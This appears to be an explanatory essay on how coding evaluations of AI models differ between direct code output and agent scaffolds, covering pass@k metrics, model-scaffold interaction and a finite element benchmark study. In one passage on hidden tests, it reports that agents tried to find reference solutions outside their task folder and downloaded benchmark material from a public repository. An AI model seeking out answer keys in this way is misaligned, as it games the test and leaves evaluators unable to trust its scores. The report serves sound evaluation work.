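# Direct code output or agent scaffolding: how the choice changes what a coding evaluation measures

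## The settings, from one response to a full coding agent

A coding evaluation tests how well an AI system writes software. It consists of programming tasks and a grader, usually a program that runs the submitted code against tests and counts a task as solved if every test passes. The systems are large language models, which produce text, including code, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the main method for earlier models was the single-turn test, which grades the model's response to one prompt. Many evaluations now also give the model a computer, so it can open files, run its program, read the errors and change the code before submitting.

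In the direct-output setting, a model gives its finished code in one response, with no tools and no chance to run or revise the code. Some papers call this single-pass or single-turn. In the agentic setting, the model works over several steps and chooses its own actions inside software called a scaffold, or what many engineers call a harness. The scaffold builds the prompts, provides the tools, returns the results and controls when the run ends. Several other settings fall between these two. A model can score quite differently in the direct and agentic settings, and the ranking of two models can reverse, so a benchmark score means little until the reader knows which setting produced it.

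### One small task in six settings

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems. One problem is to write a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd elements in even positions. The prompt includes three examples: [5, 8, 7, 1] gives 12, [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] gives 9, and [30, 13, 24, 321] gives 0. Python counts positions from zero, so in the first example 5 and 7 are in positions 0 and 2, and the sum is 12. A program that counts from one would pick out 8 and 1, drop the 8 because it is even, and return 1. Codex, the 12-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues tested, wrote a correct function for this problem in about 17% of its attempts. Current models should find the problem trivial, but it is small enough to follow through every setting.

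In direct output the model reads the prompt, writes the function and stops. It works only from the prompt and what it retained from training. It has one attempt, uses tokens for only one answer, and has no control over what happens afterwards. The evaluator always has to choose a prompt, an output format and a token limit. Chen and colleagues built each prompt from a header, a function signature and a description, and cut the output off as soon as the model began another function or class. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, tested 15 models on engineering simulation code and capped each direct response at a number of tokens that ran from 32,768 for one model to 1,048,576 for another. A model that could solve the problem still fails if it reaches its limit halfway through the function.

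Within a single response, current models often write a long chain of reasoning before the code, and Hamdi and colleagues set reasoning to high for their direct-output trials. In that reasoning, a model could work through [5, 8, 7, 1] by hand and notice that counting from one gives the wrong sum. This still differs from acting in an environment, where running the function returns a result from outside the model. A thought, as *ReAct* (2022) defines it, adds to the text the model works from but doesn't change the outside world, so it produces no observation.

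The simplest way to give a model more chances is to draw several samples and select one. The model generates each sample from the same prompt without seeing the others, so it gains attempts and tokens but no information. At 17% per attempt, five independent samples include at least one correct function about 61% of the time (1 − 0.83⁵), but someone still has to identify it. A version of Codex with further training solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample per problem. With 100 samples, it solved 44.5% when Chen and colleagues chose the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, and 77.5% when they chose a sample that passed the grader's own tests. The last figure is an upper limit, since users seldom have the grader's tests.

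A retry after an error message gives the model new information. If the first function counts from one, the scaffold runs it, gets 1 instead of 12, and sends the mismatch back with a request for a fix. Output, errors and test results returned this way are called execution feedback. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* describes a benchmark of 225 exercises that allows exactly one such retry and uses the pass rate after the second attempt as its main score. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) examines a longer version, in which one model call explains why the code failed and another writes the repair. In both versions the scaffold controls when a retry happens, so the model controls only what it writes.

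A retry gives the model both the error and another attempt, so a gain after a retry is weak evidence of learning from the error unless someone has also tried a retry without it. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the two effects with a design borrowed from drug trials, using short Python problems and three small models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Some retries started afresh with no mention of the failure, some included only a notice that the program had failed, and some included the real test output. The real output did not measurably improve results over the bare notice. Starting afresh was the best option below 7 billion parameters and tied with the best at 7 billion, apparently because a model that sees its failed program tends to write it again. Between 33% and 68% of such retries were near-copies. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) reports a more favorable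 result for repair on HumanEval. Across four models, up to five attempts with error messages used 11% to 54% fewer tokens than five independent samples, with comparable or better pass rates, and the messages helped the more capable models more. However, the repairs and the samples also differed in temperature, the setting for randomness, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the messages.

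A fixed pipeline calls the model at set points, in an order its programmer chose. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source coding scaffolds. The clearest pipeline among them is Agentless, which fixes bugs in existing projects. It narrows the search from files to functions to lines over successive model calls, generates 20 candidate fixes by default, and picks one by majority vote. For the small task, a pipeline might sample ten functions from the model, run each on the three examples, discard those that fail, and submit the most common of the rest. The model gets better-chosen context, more attempts and a larger share of tokens, but it doesn't choose the next step.

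That changes with a minimal scaffold, which has little more than a loop and one or two tools. The best-known is mini-SWE-agent, whose single tool is a command line. Hamdi and colleagues wrote another, SimpleAgent, which lets the model either run Python code or submit. Given the small task, a model in SimpleAgent could write the function, add the three examples as checks, run the code, see that the first check returned 1, correct the counting, run it again and submit. It would be choosing to test those examples without being told to, and could equally have tried an empty list or submitted after one careless run. The model controls which information it gets and how it uses its attempts, within a limit of 200 iterations and two million tokens.

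A product scaffold is a full coding agent that a company or project releases for users, such as Codex CLI or Claude Code. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes Claude Code as the layer that provides a model's tools and manages its context. The tools cover file editing, search, shell commands and the web, and the model can start subagents, which are separate model sessions that each handle a subtask and return a summary. Most of these tools would go unused on a one-line function. In a real project, though, the model could look up how neighbouring functions count positions and follow their convention, which is information no prompt-only setting supplies. The model has more actions to choose from, but the product also controls more of the session. It summarises old conversation automatically and, in one permission mode, blocks actions that a classifier judges risky.

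### The parts of a scaffold

The tools are the actions a model can request. Their number ranges from none in Aider, where the user selects the files, to 37 types of action in Moatless Tools. Rombaut found that the scaffolds in which the model decides what to do next all cover the same four jobs: reading, searching, editing and executing. The loop carries out each request and calls the model again with the result. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of a request to fix the failing tests in a file. In the first turn, the model runs the tests and gets three failures. In the next, it reads the source file and the test file. It then edits the source and reruns the tests, which pass, and finally writes a short message to the user.

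Every turn makes the conversation longer, but a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. Context management determines which text is kept. OpenCode, for example, first truncates tool outputs older than the most recent 40,000 tokens, then has a model summarise the rest. The version of mini-SWE-agent that Rombaut examined had no context management and crashed when the window overflowed, so a long task could fail for reasons unrelated to the model's programming ability.

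Retries can be added to the loop. Aider runs a code checker and tests after an edit and returns any errors to the model, up to a set number of rounds, whereas SWE-agent can make several complete attempts and have a reviewer model choose among them. Stopping rules also differ. Anthropic's loop stops at the first response without a tool request, while SimpleAgent accepts a submission only if the model has run some code and the latest run finished without an error. Budgets end runs that haven't met a stopping rule. Hamdi and colleagues limited each trial to two hours of clock time and also capped tokens and iterations. A tight budget alone can decide the outcome. In Anthropic's example, a limit of two tool-using turns would have stopped the session just before the edit that fixed the bug.

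All of this runs inside what Anthropic calls the evaluation harness, the infrastructure that assigns tasks, records the runs and grades them. It is different from the scaffold, or agent harness, though both are called a "harness".

### A score belongs to a model and a scaffold

Each of these parts can change the result, so a score should be labeled with both the model and the scaffold. A statement such as "model M scores 65%" omits the scaffold. Let B(M, S) be the benchmark score of model M in scaffold S, where S includes the prompt, the tools, the budget and the reasoning setting. Direct output is one possible value of S.

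*Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the omission can hide. It compares nine leaderboard entries for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Scores ranged from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in a scaffold named ForgeCode. Run-to-run noise, the variation between runs of an identical setup, is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 22 points when the stated margins of error are between 1.6 and 2.9. But different teams built and configured the nine systems, so readers cannot tell from the table which part of S made the difference.

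If a change of scaffold added the same number of points to every model, S would matter little for comparing models. Take two invented ones. Model A scores 60% in direct output and 70% in some scaffold; model B scores 50% and 75%. A gained 10 points and B gained 25. The 15-point difference between those gains is the model-scaffold interaction, the part of a score difference that arises because a scaffold helps some models more than others:

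$$[B(M_B, S_2) - B(M_B, S_1)] - [B(M_A, S_2) - B(M_A, S_1)]$$

Here the interaction is large enough to cause a rank reversal, so A wins in one setting and loses in the other. An interaction of five points would have left A ahead in both. To find the most a model can do, an evaluator would search over many values of S by varying prompts, tools, budgets or training, which is called elicitation. An evaluator comparing models may prefer to hold S fixed.

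### Hidden tests and the tests an agent can run

Hidden tests decide the score, and the model should not have access to them while it works. HumanEval has 7.7 tests per problem on average, while the prompt for the small task shows three examples. In the agentic setting, a model can run those examples, any tests the task supplies and any it writes itself, but the code may pass all of them and still be wrong. For the small task, a function that adds up the single-digit numbers in even positions correctly returns 12, 9 and 0 on the three examples but fails on a list that contains only 11.

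SimpleAgent's requirement that the last run be error-free does not close this gap, because the model wrote everything it ran. By contrast, the retry prompt in the Aider benchmark that Epoch AI describes contains errors from the exercise's tests, so the model makes its second attempt with feedback from the same tests that decide its score. Tools also make it harder to keep hidden tests from the model. In preliminary runs with OpenHands, an open-source agent framework, Hamdi and colleagues saw the agent try to find the reference solutions outside the task's folder, and they then put it in an isolated container.

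### Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Model output varies from run to run, so evaluators repeat each task. One complete attempt is a trial. Suppose a task has n trials, of which c succeed. Three measures are in common use, each calculated per task and then averaged over all tasks:

$$\text{pass@}1=\frac{c}{n},\qquad \text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},\qquad \text{pass}^{k}=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

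Pass@1 estimates the chance that a single trial succeeds. Pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. The fraction in its formula is the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only failures. Pass^k estimates the chance that all k trials succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents, because one successful conversation out of several doesn't help the other customers. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the benchmark's retail tasks in a single trial, but its pass^8 on those tasks was about 25%.

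Hamdi and colleagues give an example of how one task's score depends on the measure. Three of five trials succeed, so pass@1 is 60%. Only two trials fail, so any group of three includes at least one success, and pass@3 is 100%. Just one of the ten possible groups of three consists entirely of successes, so pass^3 is 10%.

Calculating from the 60% pass rate alone gives different answers, with pass@3 at 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% and pass^3 at 0.6³ = 21.6%. On average, this shortcut underestimates pass@k and overestimates pass^k, while the counting formulas are unbiased. With only five trials, the counting formulas give coarse estimates for a single task and become informative only over many tasks. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem to make their estimates more stable.

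None of these measures counts the work done inside a trial. An agent may write, run and discard a dozen versions of the function before it submits, and pass@1 treats the whole run as one attempt. Direct-output pass@1 and agentic pass@1 therefore use the same formula, but the model can do far more work in one than in the other. A fair comparison requires recording tokens and time along with the score. The pass rate after a retry with feedback is also not the same as pass@2, because pass@2 assumes two independent trials and the retry depends on the first failure.

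## The arguments for direct output and for agents

An evaluator can run the same model in any of these settings, and the best choice depends on what the score is for. A research group may want to know which of two models is better. A company may want to know how well a coding tool will work for its engineers. A safety institute may want to know the most a model could do if someone worked hard to improve its performance. Readers often treat a single published score as the answer to all three questions.

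In terms of B(M, S), an evaluator comparing models can fix S at direct output, but could equally fix it at a minimal scaffold. Predicting performance in use means setting S to whatever scaffold the users will have. Finding the most a model can do is a matter of elicitation, and the evaluator keeps the highest score:

$$B_{\max}(M)=\max_{S\in\mathcal{S}}B(M,S)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of settings the evaluator tried. A better setting may exist outside that set, so the true maximum could be higher. Luck can also inflate the best of many noisy scores, so a careful evaluator runs the top-scoring setting again.

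Evaluators also recommend choosing a scaffold to suit the purpose of the evaluation. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* recommends a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for assessing frontier capabilities. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed leaderboard results for 18 models, advise using the deployed scaffold to predict typical performance and the best of several scaffolds to estimate the maximum. For comparing models, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends several scaffolds instead of one, to avoid crediting a model with an advantage that only one scaffold gives it. All of this advice concerns agentic benchmarks. Direct output is another way to compare models, and most arguments for it concern that use.

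Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that when an evaluation's purpose is left unstated, readers treat the same agent score as a property of the model, a sign of progress in the field, and a property of the deployed agent. They consider only the last reading well defined, because the model and the scaffold produced the score together.

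### The case for direct output

The case for direct output rests on five claims, each of which needs some qualification: it leaves the evaluator fewer choices to make, costs little, is easy to rerun, prevents the model from looking up the answers, and lets the evaluator credit a correct program to the model.

Building a scaffold involves many decisions. The 13 scaffolds that Rombaut examined use seven strategies for shortening a long conversation, and settings such as iteration limits, cost caps and default models can also affect a score. Direct output removes most of these decisions. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2025) tests models on code for the finite element method, which engineers use to simulate how structures respond to forces. It uses direct output throughout, puts every task into one template, and saves each prompt before calling the model.

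Some choices remain even then. FEM-Bench fails any program with an import that the task didn't list, so a correct calculation can score zero. Epoch AI compared four implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and found that they used different prompts and default temperatures from 0 to 1. The companies that host models add more variation, since some cut responses off before the requested token limit. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one model, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs of one implementation varied by about as much, so these choices may matter little on a simple test.

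Mohammadzadeh and colleagues also checked whether their prompt was lowering models' scores. An automatic prompt optimizer found no general instruction that helped, and it improved scores only when it added engineering knowledge taken from the tasks. They conclude that the differences between models reflect real capability. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because a prompt that is good in general may still suit one model better than another.

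The argument that direct output costs less is easier to accept. Hamdi and colleagues ran 15 models in direct output but only six as agents, and they name the cost of repeated execution as a limit on what they could test. For the same money, an evaluator using direct output can test more models, or run more trials per task to reduce noise. The saving shrinks when models reason at length, though. The highest cap Hamdi and colleagues set for a single response is about half the token budget of one of their agent runs. Even if direct output costs less, a company choosing a model for its coding agent would learn little from a thousand direct-output trials if the models rank differently once they can run code.

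The strongest argument for direct output when an evaluation is rerun on newer models comes from Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CurveShift*. They tested whether models released since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, had improved especially on hard tasks. They couldn't tell from agentic benchmarks, because newer models usually run in newer scaffolds, and a gain could come from either. When they restricted the hardest tasks in agent results from the research organization METR to one scaffold that spanned both periods, only one newer model remained, and it wasn't a reasoning model. They then used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems that models answer without a scaffold. This let them compare 66 models on 1,055 problems and attribute a small extra gain on the hardest ones to the models.

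However, this problem comes from how people have run agents, and an evaluator could avoid it by running every new model in the same unchanged, minimal scaffold. Direct output also doesn't help once old models are unavailable. Meng and colleagues note that providers no longer serve the leading models from before September 2024, so nobody can now run the same comparison on a new benchmark. Hamdi and colleagues lost access to one model at its provider partway through their study and had to finish its runs elsewhere. An evaluator who wants comparisons over time needs to run each model while it is available and keep the outputs.

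A model without tools cannot look up answers during the test. In Hamdi and colleagues' OpenHands runs, which allowed internet access, agents downloaded material from the public FEM-Bench repository, which held tasks from the earlier version of the benchmark. Epoch AI warns that an agent with web search may find the original dataset, and that blocking the relevant sites requires constantly updating a list of them. Evaluators can also switch off internet access, as Hamdi and colleagues did for SimpleAgent. Direct output gives no protection if the model saw the answers during training. Using new problems reduces that risk in either setting, but in the LiveCodeBench data that Meng and colleagues used, only about 15% of the model-problem pairs involve a problem published after the model's release.

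The claim about credit matters most for comparing models. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues call single-response reasoning "more fundamental" than agentic work, because agents can make up for gaps in their knowledge through trial and error. In one of their tasks, for example, the model must calculate the load at which a frame buckles, and the reference solution uses ten helper functions. Nine of ten models succeeded when the prompt supplied all ten functions, but all ten failed when it supplied none. No model could write one of the central formulas, the one for geometric stiffness, even as a separate task. This failure points to missing knowledge, which would be harder to see if the models could keep adjusting the formula until the output looked right.

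Still, direct output favours models trained to reason at length before answering. They can check and correct their work within a single response, while models that learned to find mistakes by running code have to work without that tool. Meng and colleagues accept that their results include this reasoning, and that switching it off or equalising computation would measure something else. They found some sign that reasoning models had an extra gain on hard problems over other models of the same period, but an earlier, less complete sample showed the opposite. Even a clear gain wouldn't show that the test was unfair, because reasoning may help agents just as much.

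The model itself also reads the error message and decides what to change. Unaided recall is "more fundamental" only if the evaluator wants to measure knowledge.

More basically, direct output limits which tasks an evaluator can set. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real bug reports in Python projects, and finding the code that needs to change can be a large part of the work. In a direct-output version, someone other than the model has to choose which files go into the prompt, which is already part of the task. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that on long tasks the scaffold is part of the task, so a version without one isn't well defined. Direct output can rank models on self-contained problems, but the ranking may not hold for tasks that begin with finding the relevant code.

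### The case for agents

Programmers usually run their code, fix the errors and run it again before handing it in. A test that forbids models from doing this measures them under a restriction few users would impose.

However, running code gives only some of the feedback that programmers get. Gorinova and colleagues divide the feedback in agentic software work into three loops. Tests and code checks return results within seconds or minutes, reviews within minutes or hours, and accepted changes, incidents and customer complaints within days or weeks. Most coding benchmarks let an agent use only the fastest loop, which is closer to a programmer's job than direct output is but still differs from it. An evaluation can also be useful without resembling the job, as an eye test is for drivers. In some fields, running the code reveals little, because a simulation can finish without an error and still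 be physically wrong.

A better argument for agents is that deployed models run inside scaffolds. Epoch AI describes SWE-bench Verified as a test of the skills that coding tools such as Cursor and Claude Code require. For a company about to adopt such a tool, few measurements are more useful than a score obtained with that tool on tasks like its own.

But most models work in more than one scaffold. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, warns that a model overfitted to one scaffold may do much worse in another. DeepSeek tested its model in eight configurations, including Claude Code and Codex, and reports that the model's abilities transferred well. A result from one configuration would have been only indirect evidence about the other seven.

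Models are harder to compare when a company trains its model inside its own scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could train Claude within Claude Code while adjusting Claude Code to suit Claude, which would give the pair an advantage that outsiders couldn't easily copy. Their data can't show whether this is happening. *DCAS* (2026) offers more direct evidence that training can make a model depend on a particular scaffold. Every fine-tuned model in that study lost performance in at least one scaffold outside its training, and the fine-tuned models' scores varied more between scaffolds than the base models' scores did. An evaluator who runs each model in its maker's product may therefore report an advantage that disappears in other scaffolds. Running every model in the same unfamiliar scaffold may lower a model's score because it never learned to use the tools. Product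 scores are more useful to someone buying the product, while scores from a common scaffold are more useful to someone building their own.

Direct output can also understate what a model can do, which is a serious fault when an evaluation is meant to find the limit of the model's ability. A safety institute that tested only single responses could pass a model that would succeed after two rounds of debugging. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), a study of general assistant tasks, describes published agent scores as mixing what a model can do with what its scaffold lets it do. Starace predicted that the scaffold would matter less for more capable models, but on the harder tasks the most capable of three Claude models gained the most from the more structured scaffolds.

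An agent score can also be too low. An agent may use up its budget before submitting anything, and some models in the study by Hamdi and colleagues did worse as agents on tasks they had solved in a single response. A search for a model's maximum performance should therefore include direct output as well as scaffolds.

A high agent score may depend heavily on the work of the engineers who built the scaffold. The scaffold might choose among many candidate fixes by vote, as Agentless does, or contain instructions that its programmers refined over hundreds of failed runs on similar tasks. Users of the product benefit from that work, but a reader who sees only the model's name on a leaderboard will credit the model for it.

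The problem grows when one model has received more of this effort than another. Epoch AI warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark and makes direct comparison difficult. An uncustomised scaffold may also favour one model, because its designers may have developed it around that model. Zhang and colleagues cite a case from LangChain, an agent software company, in which a scaffold tuned around one model gave a lower score with another. An evaluator could allow the same number of hours of tuning for every model, but engineers who already knew how one model behaves would make more progress with it in that time. Direct output has a milder form of the same problem, because people can tune prompts too.

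### Whether the model can be separated from the scaffold

Much of this assumes that a model's contribution to a score can be separated from the scaffold's. One objection is that this separation is artificial. A deployed agent is always a model in a scaffold, so it would be a mistake to ask which of them produced the score. Zhang and colleagues accept this as a description of deployment, but answer that anyone comparing models still has to isolate the model's contribution, because otherwise readers can't learn anything reliable about the models from the ranking.

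For a given scaffold, they are right. A company can keep its scaffold and swap in another model, so the effect of the swap is a real quantity that it can measure. A contribution that holds across scaffolds is harder to define. Zhang and colleagues propose running several models in several scaffolds and splitting the variance of the scores into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(B)=\mathrm{Var}_M\big(\mathbb{E}_S[B]\big)+\mathrm{Var}_S\big(\mathbb{E}_M[B]\big)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{interaction})$$

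The model part is how much the models differ in their average score over the scaffolds. The scaffold part is how much the scaffolds differ in their average score over the models. The remaining variation is the model-scaffold interaction.

Two invented models, C and D, show what this split can and can't reveal. Both attempt the same 100 self-contained tasks in three settings.

| Model | Direct output | Company's scaffold | Best scaffold found |
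|---|---|---|---|
| C | 70 | 75 | 90 |
| D | 55 | 85 | 88 |

C writes 70 correct programs in a single response and repairs 5 of its 30 failures in the company's scaffold, for a total of 75. D gets only 55 right at first but repairs 30 of its 45 failures, for a total of 85. A team whose software must use generated code without running it first should choose C, while the company should choose D. An institute that wants to know the most each model can do would find C slightly ahead. These scores are all correct even though the ranking changes, because C writes better first drafts and D finishes more tasks in the company's scaffold.

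In the first two columns, C averages 72.5 and D averages 70, so by the formula the model part of the variance is only about 1.6 out of 117.2, or 1%. The scaffold part is 65% and the interaction 33%. The choice of model still matters, since the worse model solves 15 fewer tasks in direct output and 10 fewer in the company's scaffold. The model part is small because these two differences favour opposite models and almost cancel. Including the third column would change all the percentages, so the "model's contribution" depends on which scaffolds the evaluator includes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet standardised that selection.

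How much this matters depends on how strongly real models interact with scaffolds. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of the agentic benchmark CORE-Bench, concludes that the effects of model and scaffold are "not cleanly separable". The scaffold limits the routes to a solution, and the model determines how well the agent uses them. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) supports a position in between, since strong models tended to remain strong in different scaffolds but their exact order changed. If that holds generally, one fixed scaffold is enough to tell strong models from weak ones but not to rank models of similar ability.

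### Benchmarks designed for one response

In a June 2026 position paper, Gorinova and colleagues argue that the field is using benchmarks from an earlier period. They say HumanEval, LiveCodeBench, SWE-bench and others were designed to test whether a language model could write working code "in one go". Programmers now use agents, but the benchmarks still give a single score for the model, scaffold and environment combined. All six authors work at Tessl, which has published its own frameworks for evaluating coding agents, so they have some stake in the matter.

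The historical claim fits HumanEval and LiveCodeBench well but SWE-bench less well. Elsewhere in the paper, Gorinova and colleagues place SWE-bench in a separate family of benchmarks that grade agents on changes to real projects. A benchmark's origins also don't determine how people can use it. The HumanEval grader runs the function it receives, whether the model wrote it in one response or after ten test runs. The paper's complaint about the single number is stronger, because a total for the whole system doesn't show an engineer which part to improve.

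They also object that SWE-bench takes its tests from one accepted solution and may reject a valid alternative. That would be a defect in either setting, so it gives no reason to prefer direct output or agents.

Gorinova and colleagues also want to keep direct output. They accept that benchmarks of short, self-contained problems correctly target the model as one component of an agent. They answer the objection that end-to-end scores reflect real use by saying that software engineers settled a similar question by using both unit tests, which check one part of a program, and integration tests, which check the parts together. An integration test is closer to deployment, but it doesn't show which part broke.

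This is a good reason to run both settings, but the comparison with unit tests is not exact. Inside an agent, the model also decides which files to open, interprets errors and judges when the work is finished. Direct output tests only how well it writes code unaided. D failed 45 tasks in direct output but was still the better choice for the company's agent, whereas a software component that failed 45% of its unit tests would normally need fixing before use. A fuller set of unit tests for models would also cover the other skills. For instance, an evaluator could give every model the same broken program and error message and grade the repairs.

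### What only experiments can settle

Some of these disagreements are about which question matters, and no measurement will resolve them, but others are factual. If direct output ranked models in nearly the same order as agents do, its low cost would make it the obvious choice for most comparisons. Testing this requires running the same models on the same tasks in both settings, with enough trials to distinguish a rank reversal from run-to-run noise.

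Testing the claim that direct output understates ability requires a control for extra attempts, as testing the benefit of a retry does. A fair test would let the direct-output model spend the agent's token budget on independent samples and give it a realistic way to choose among them. If the agent still did better, extra attempts alone couldn't explain the gap.

To learn how much training inside one scaffold distorts a comparison, evaluators would have to run several developers' models in each other's scaffolds and in one that none of the developers designed. Finding out whether scaffolds matter less as models improve would take longer, because evaluators would have to run successive models in the same set of scaffolds and collect the results before the older models become unavailable. The effect of models looking up answers is easier to study, because evaluators can read the run records,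 block internet access and see how much the scores fall.

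## Finite element programming: six models with and without an agent

In November 2026, Hamdi and colleagues published a comparison that holds the models and tasks fixed. They wrote 17 finite element programming tasks and had 15 models answer them with direct code output. Each model made five trials per task, or 85 in all. Six of the models then did the same 85 trials in SimpleAgent, the minimal scaffold in which a model can only run Python or submit, and again in OpenHands, where it also has a terminal, a browser, planning tools and subagents.

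### A sample task

Engineers use the finite element method when an object is too complicated to analyse whole. They divide it into small, simple pieces called elements, which meet at points called nodes. A program then works out how force relates to movement in each element, combines these relations into one large system of equations, and solves it.

One of the 17 tasks is to simulate how a solid object moves when a constant force starts to act on it, for example a metal bracket bolted to a wall when someone hangs a weight on it. The function receives the positions of the nodes, the eight nodes that form each brick-shaped element, the nodes that cannot move, the forces, the properties of the material, and the size and number of the time steps. It returns a table of displacements with one row per time step and three columns per node, one for each direction.

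In outline, the function has to solve $M a + K u = F$, where $u$ is the displacement, $a$ the acceleration, $M$ the mass, $K$ the stiffness and $F$ the applied force. With the task's default settings, each step of length $\Delta t$ moves the object forward like this:

$$a_n = M^{-1}(F-Ku_n),\qquad u_{n+1}=u_n+\Delta t\,v_n+\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta t^2 a_n,\qquad v_{n+1}=v_n+\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta t\,(a_n+a_{n+1})$$

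Some mistakes in simulation code are easy to make and hard to see in the output. For a single mass on a single spring, with mass, stiffness and force all equal to 1 and a time step of 0.1, the computed displacement is 0.005 after one step and 0.01995 after two, close to the exact value of 0.01993. If a function mistakenly stores the starting position as its first row, it still runs without an error and produces smooth, believable motion, but every row is one step late.

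The grader runs each submitted function on prepared inputs and compares the results with those of a reference program. One mismatch beyond a small tolerance fails the trial. This problem comes in two versions, one with five helper functions supplied and one with none. In direct output, GPT-5.6 Sol solved the version with helpers in all five trials and the version without them in only one. Three other problems appear in several versions, so the 17 tasks contain 11 different functions to write.

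### Scores and rankings

The table gives pass@1 for the six models and the change from direct output in points. The changes are calculated from the trial counts, so a few differ by 0.1 from what you get by subtracting the rounded scores.

| Model | Direct output | SimpleAgent | Change | OpenHands | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 85.9% | +7.1 | 84.7% | +5.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2% | 75.3% | +7.1 | 82.4% | +14.1 |
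| Kimi K3 | 62.4% | 72.9% | +10.6 | 52.9% | −9.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.6% | 60.0% | +2.4 | 57.6% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 57.6% | +3.5 | 56.5% | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 65.9% | +32.9 | 44.7% | +11.8 |
| Average | 59.0% | 69.6% | +10.6 | 63.1% | +4.1 |

Every model did better in SimpleAgent than with direct output, but the average gain is misleading because about half of it came from one model. SimpleAgent produced 54 more correct programs over 510 trials, and DeepSeek V4 Flash accounted for 28 of them. The other five models gained 6.1 points on average. In OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 14.1 points while Kimi K3 lost 9.4.

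The gap between the best and worst model was 45.9 points in direct output, 28.2 in SimpleAgent and 40.0 in OpenHands. The gap was narrower with agents only because of DeepSeek, so these results don't show that agents generally level out differences between models. Without DeepSeek, the gap grew from 24.7 points in direct output to 28.2 in SimpleAgent and 31.8 in OpenHands.

Claude Opus 5 came first and GPT-5.6 Sol second in all three settings, but the order below them changed. DeepSeek rose from sixth to fourth in SimpleAgent, overtaking GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In OpenHands, DeepSeek was last again, and Kimi K3 fell from third to fifth, behind GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

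Some of these positions are close to ties. With the 17 tasks held fixed, variation between trials gives the difference between two scores a standard error of about five points. DeepSeek leads GLM-5.2 by 5.9 points in SimpleAgent, and GLM-5.2 leads Kimi K3 by 4.7 in OpenHands, so another round of trials could reverse either result. GPT-5.6 Sol kept second place in SimpleAgent by two trials out of 85. The evidence for an interaction between model and scaffold is much stronger. DeepSeek gained 30.6 points more than GLM-5.2 from SimpleAgent, with a standard error of about seven. It remains uncertain whether DeepSeek is better than GLM-5.2 in SimpleAgent, but the 25-point deficit it had in direct output is gone.

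Anyone who used direct output to decide which models to test further would have been right about the top two, but would probably have dropped DeepSeek. In a simple agent, DeepSeek did at least as well as GLM-5.2, and it costs at most a tenth as much per token.

The choice of model could also matter more than the setting. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.1% in direct output, the highest of the 15 models and higher than any of the six did in either scaffold. Hamdi and colleagues did not run it alone as an agent.

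### Tasks gained and lost

An average can hide gains on some tasks and losses on others, so Hamdi and colleagues also compared each model's number of successes on each task. They call a task newly solved if the model went from no successes in five direct-output trials to at least one as an agent, and improved if it already had some successes and gained more. A task is degraded if the model had fewer successes as an agent but still at least one, and lost if it went from some to none. Six models and 17 tasks give 102 comparisons per scaffold.

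| Scaffold | Newly solved | Improved | Unchanged | Degraded | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleAgent | 10 | 31 | 49 | 11 | 1 |
| OpenHands | 9 | 22 | 53 | 13 | 5 |

Most of the gains were on tasks that a model could already solve some of the time. DeepSeek was the main exception, with five newly solved tasks in each scaffold. On a one-dimensional version of the dynamics problem, it went from zero successes to five in SimpleAgent.

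With only five trials, some of these changes are bound to be noise. The one task lost in SimpleAgent was solved only once in direct output. A model with a true success rate of 20% would fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so chance is enough to explain this loss. Three of the five losses in OpenHands are much larger, since the models had solved those tasks in four or five direct-output trials.

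Running out of budget explains part of this. One task simulates a material coming apart along a joint. In the version with some of the helper functions, Kimi K3 solved it in all five direct-output trials but ran out of tokens before submitting anything in all five OpenHands trials. Of the 510 OpenHands trials, 83 hit a limit, compared with nine SimpleAgent trials, and another two ended without a submission. The limit was nearly always the two-million-token one, which counts the input to every model call, so a long conversation reaches it quickly. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 account for 56 of the 94 agent trials that produced no submission.

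Among trials that ended in a submission, OpenHands got 322 of 425 correct (76%) and SimpleAgent got 355 of 501 (71%). This comparison is somewhat biased toward OpenHands, because agents probably ran out of tokens more often on harder tasks. Still, a larger token budget might have changed which scaffold scored higher.

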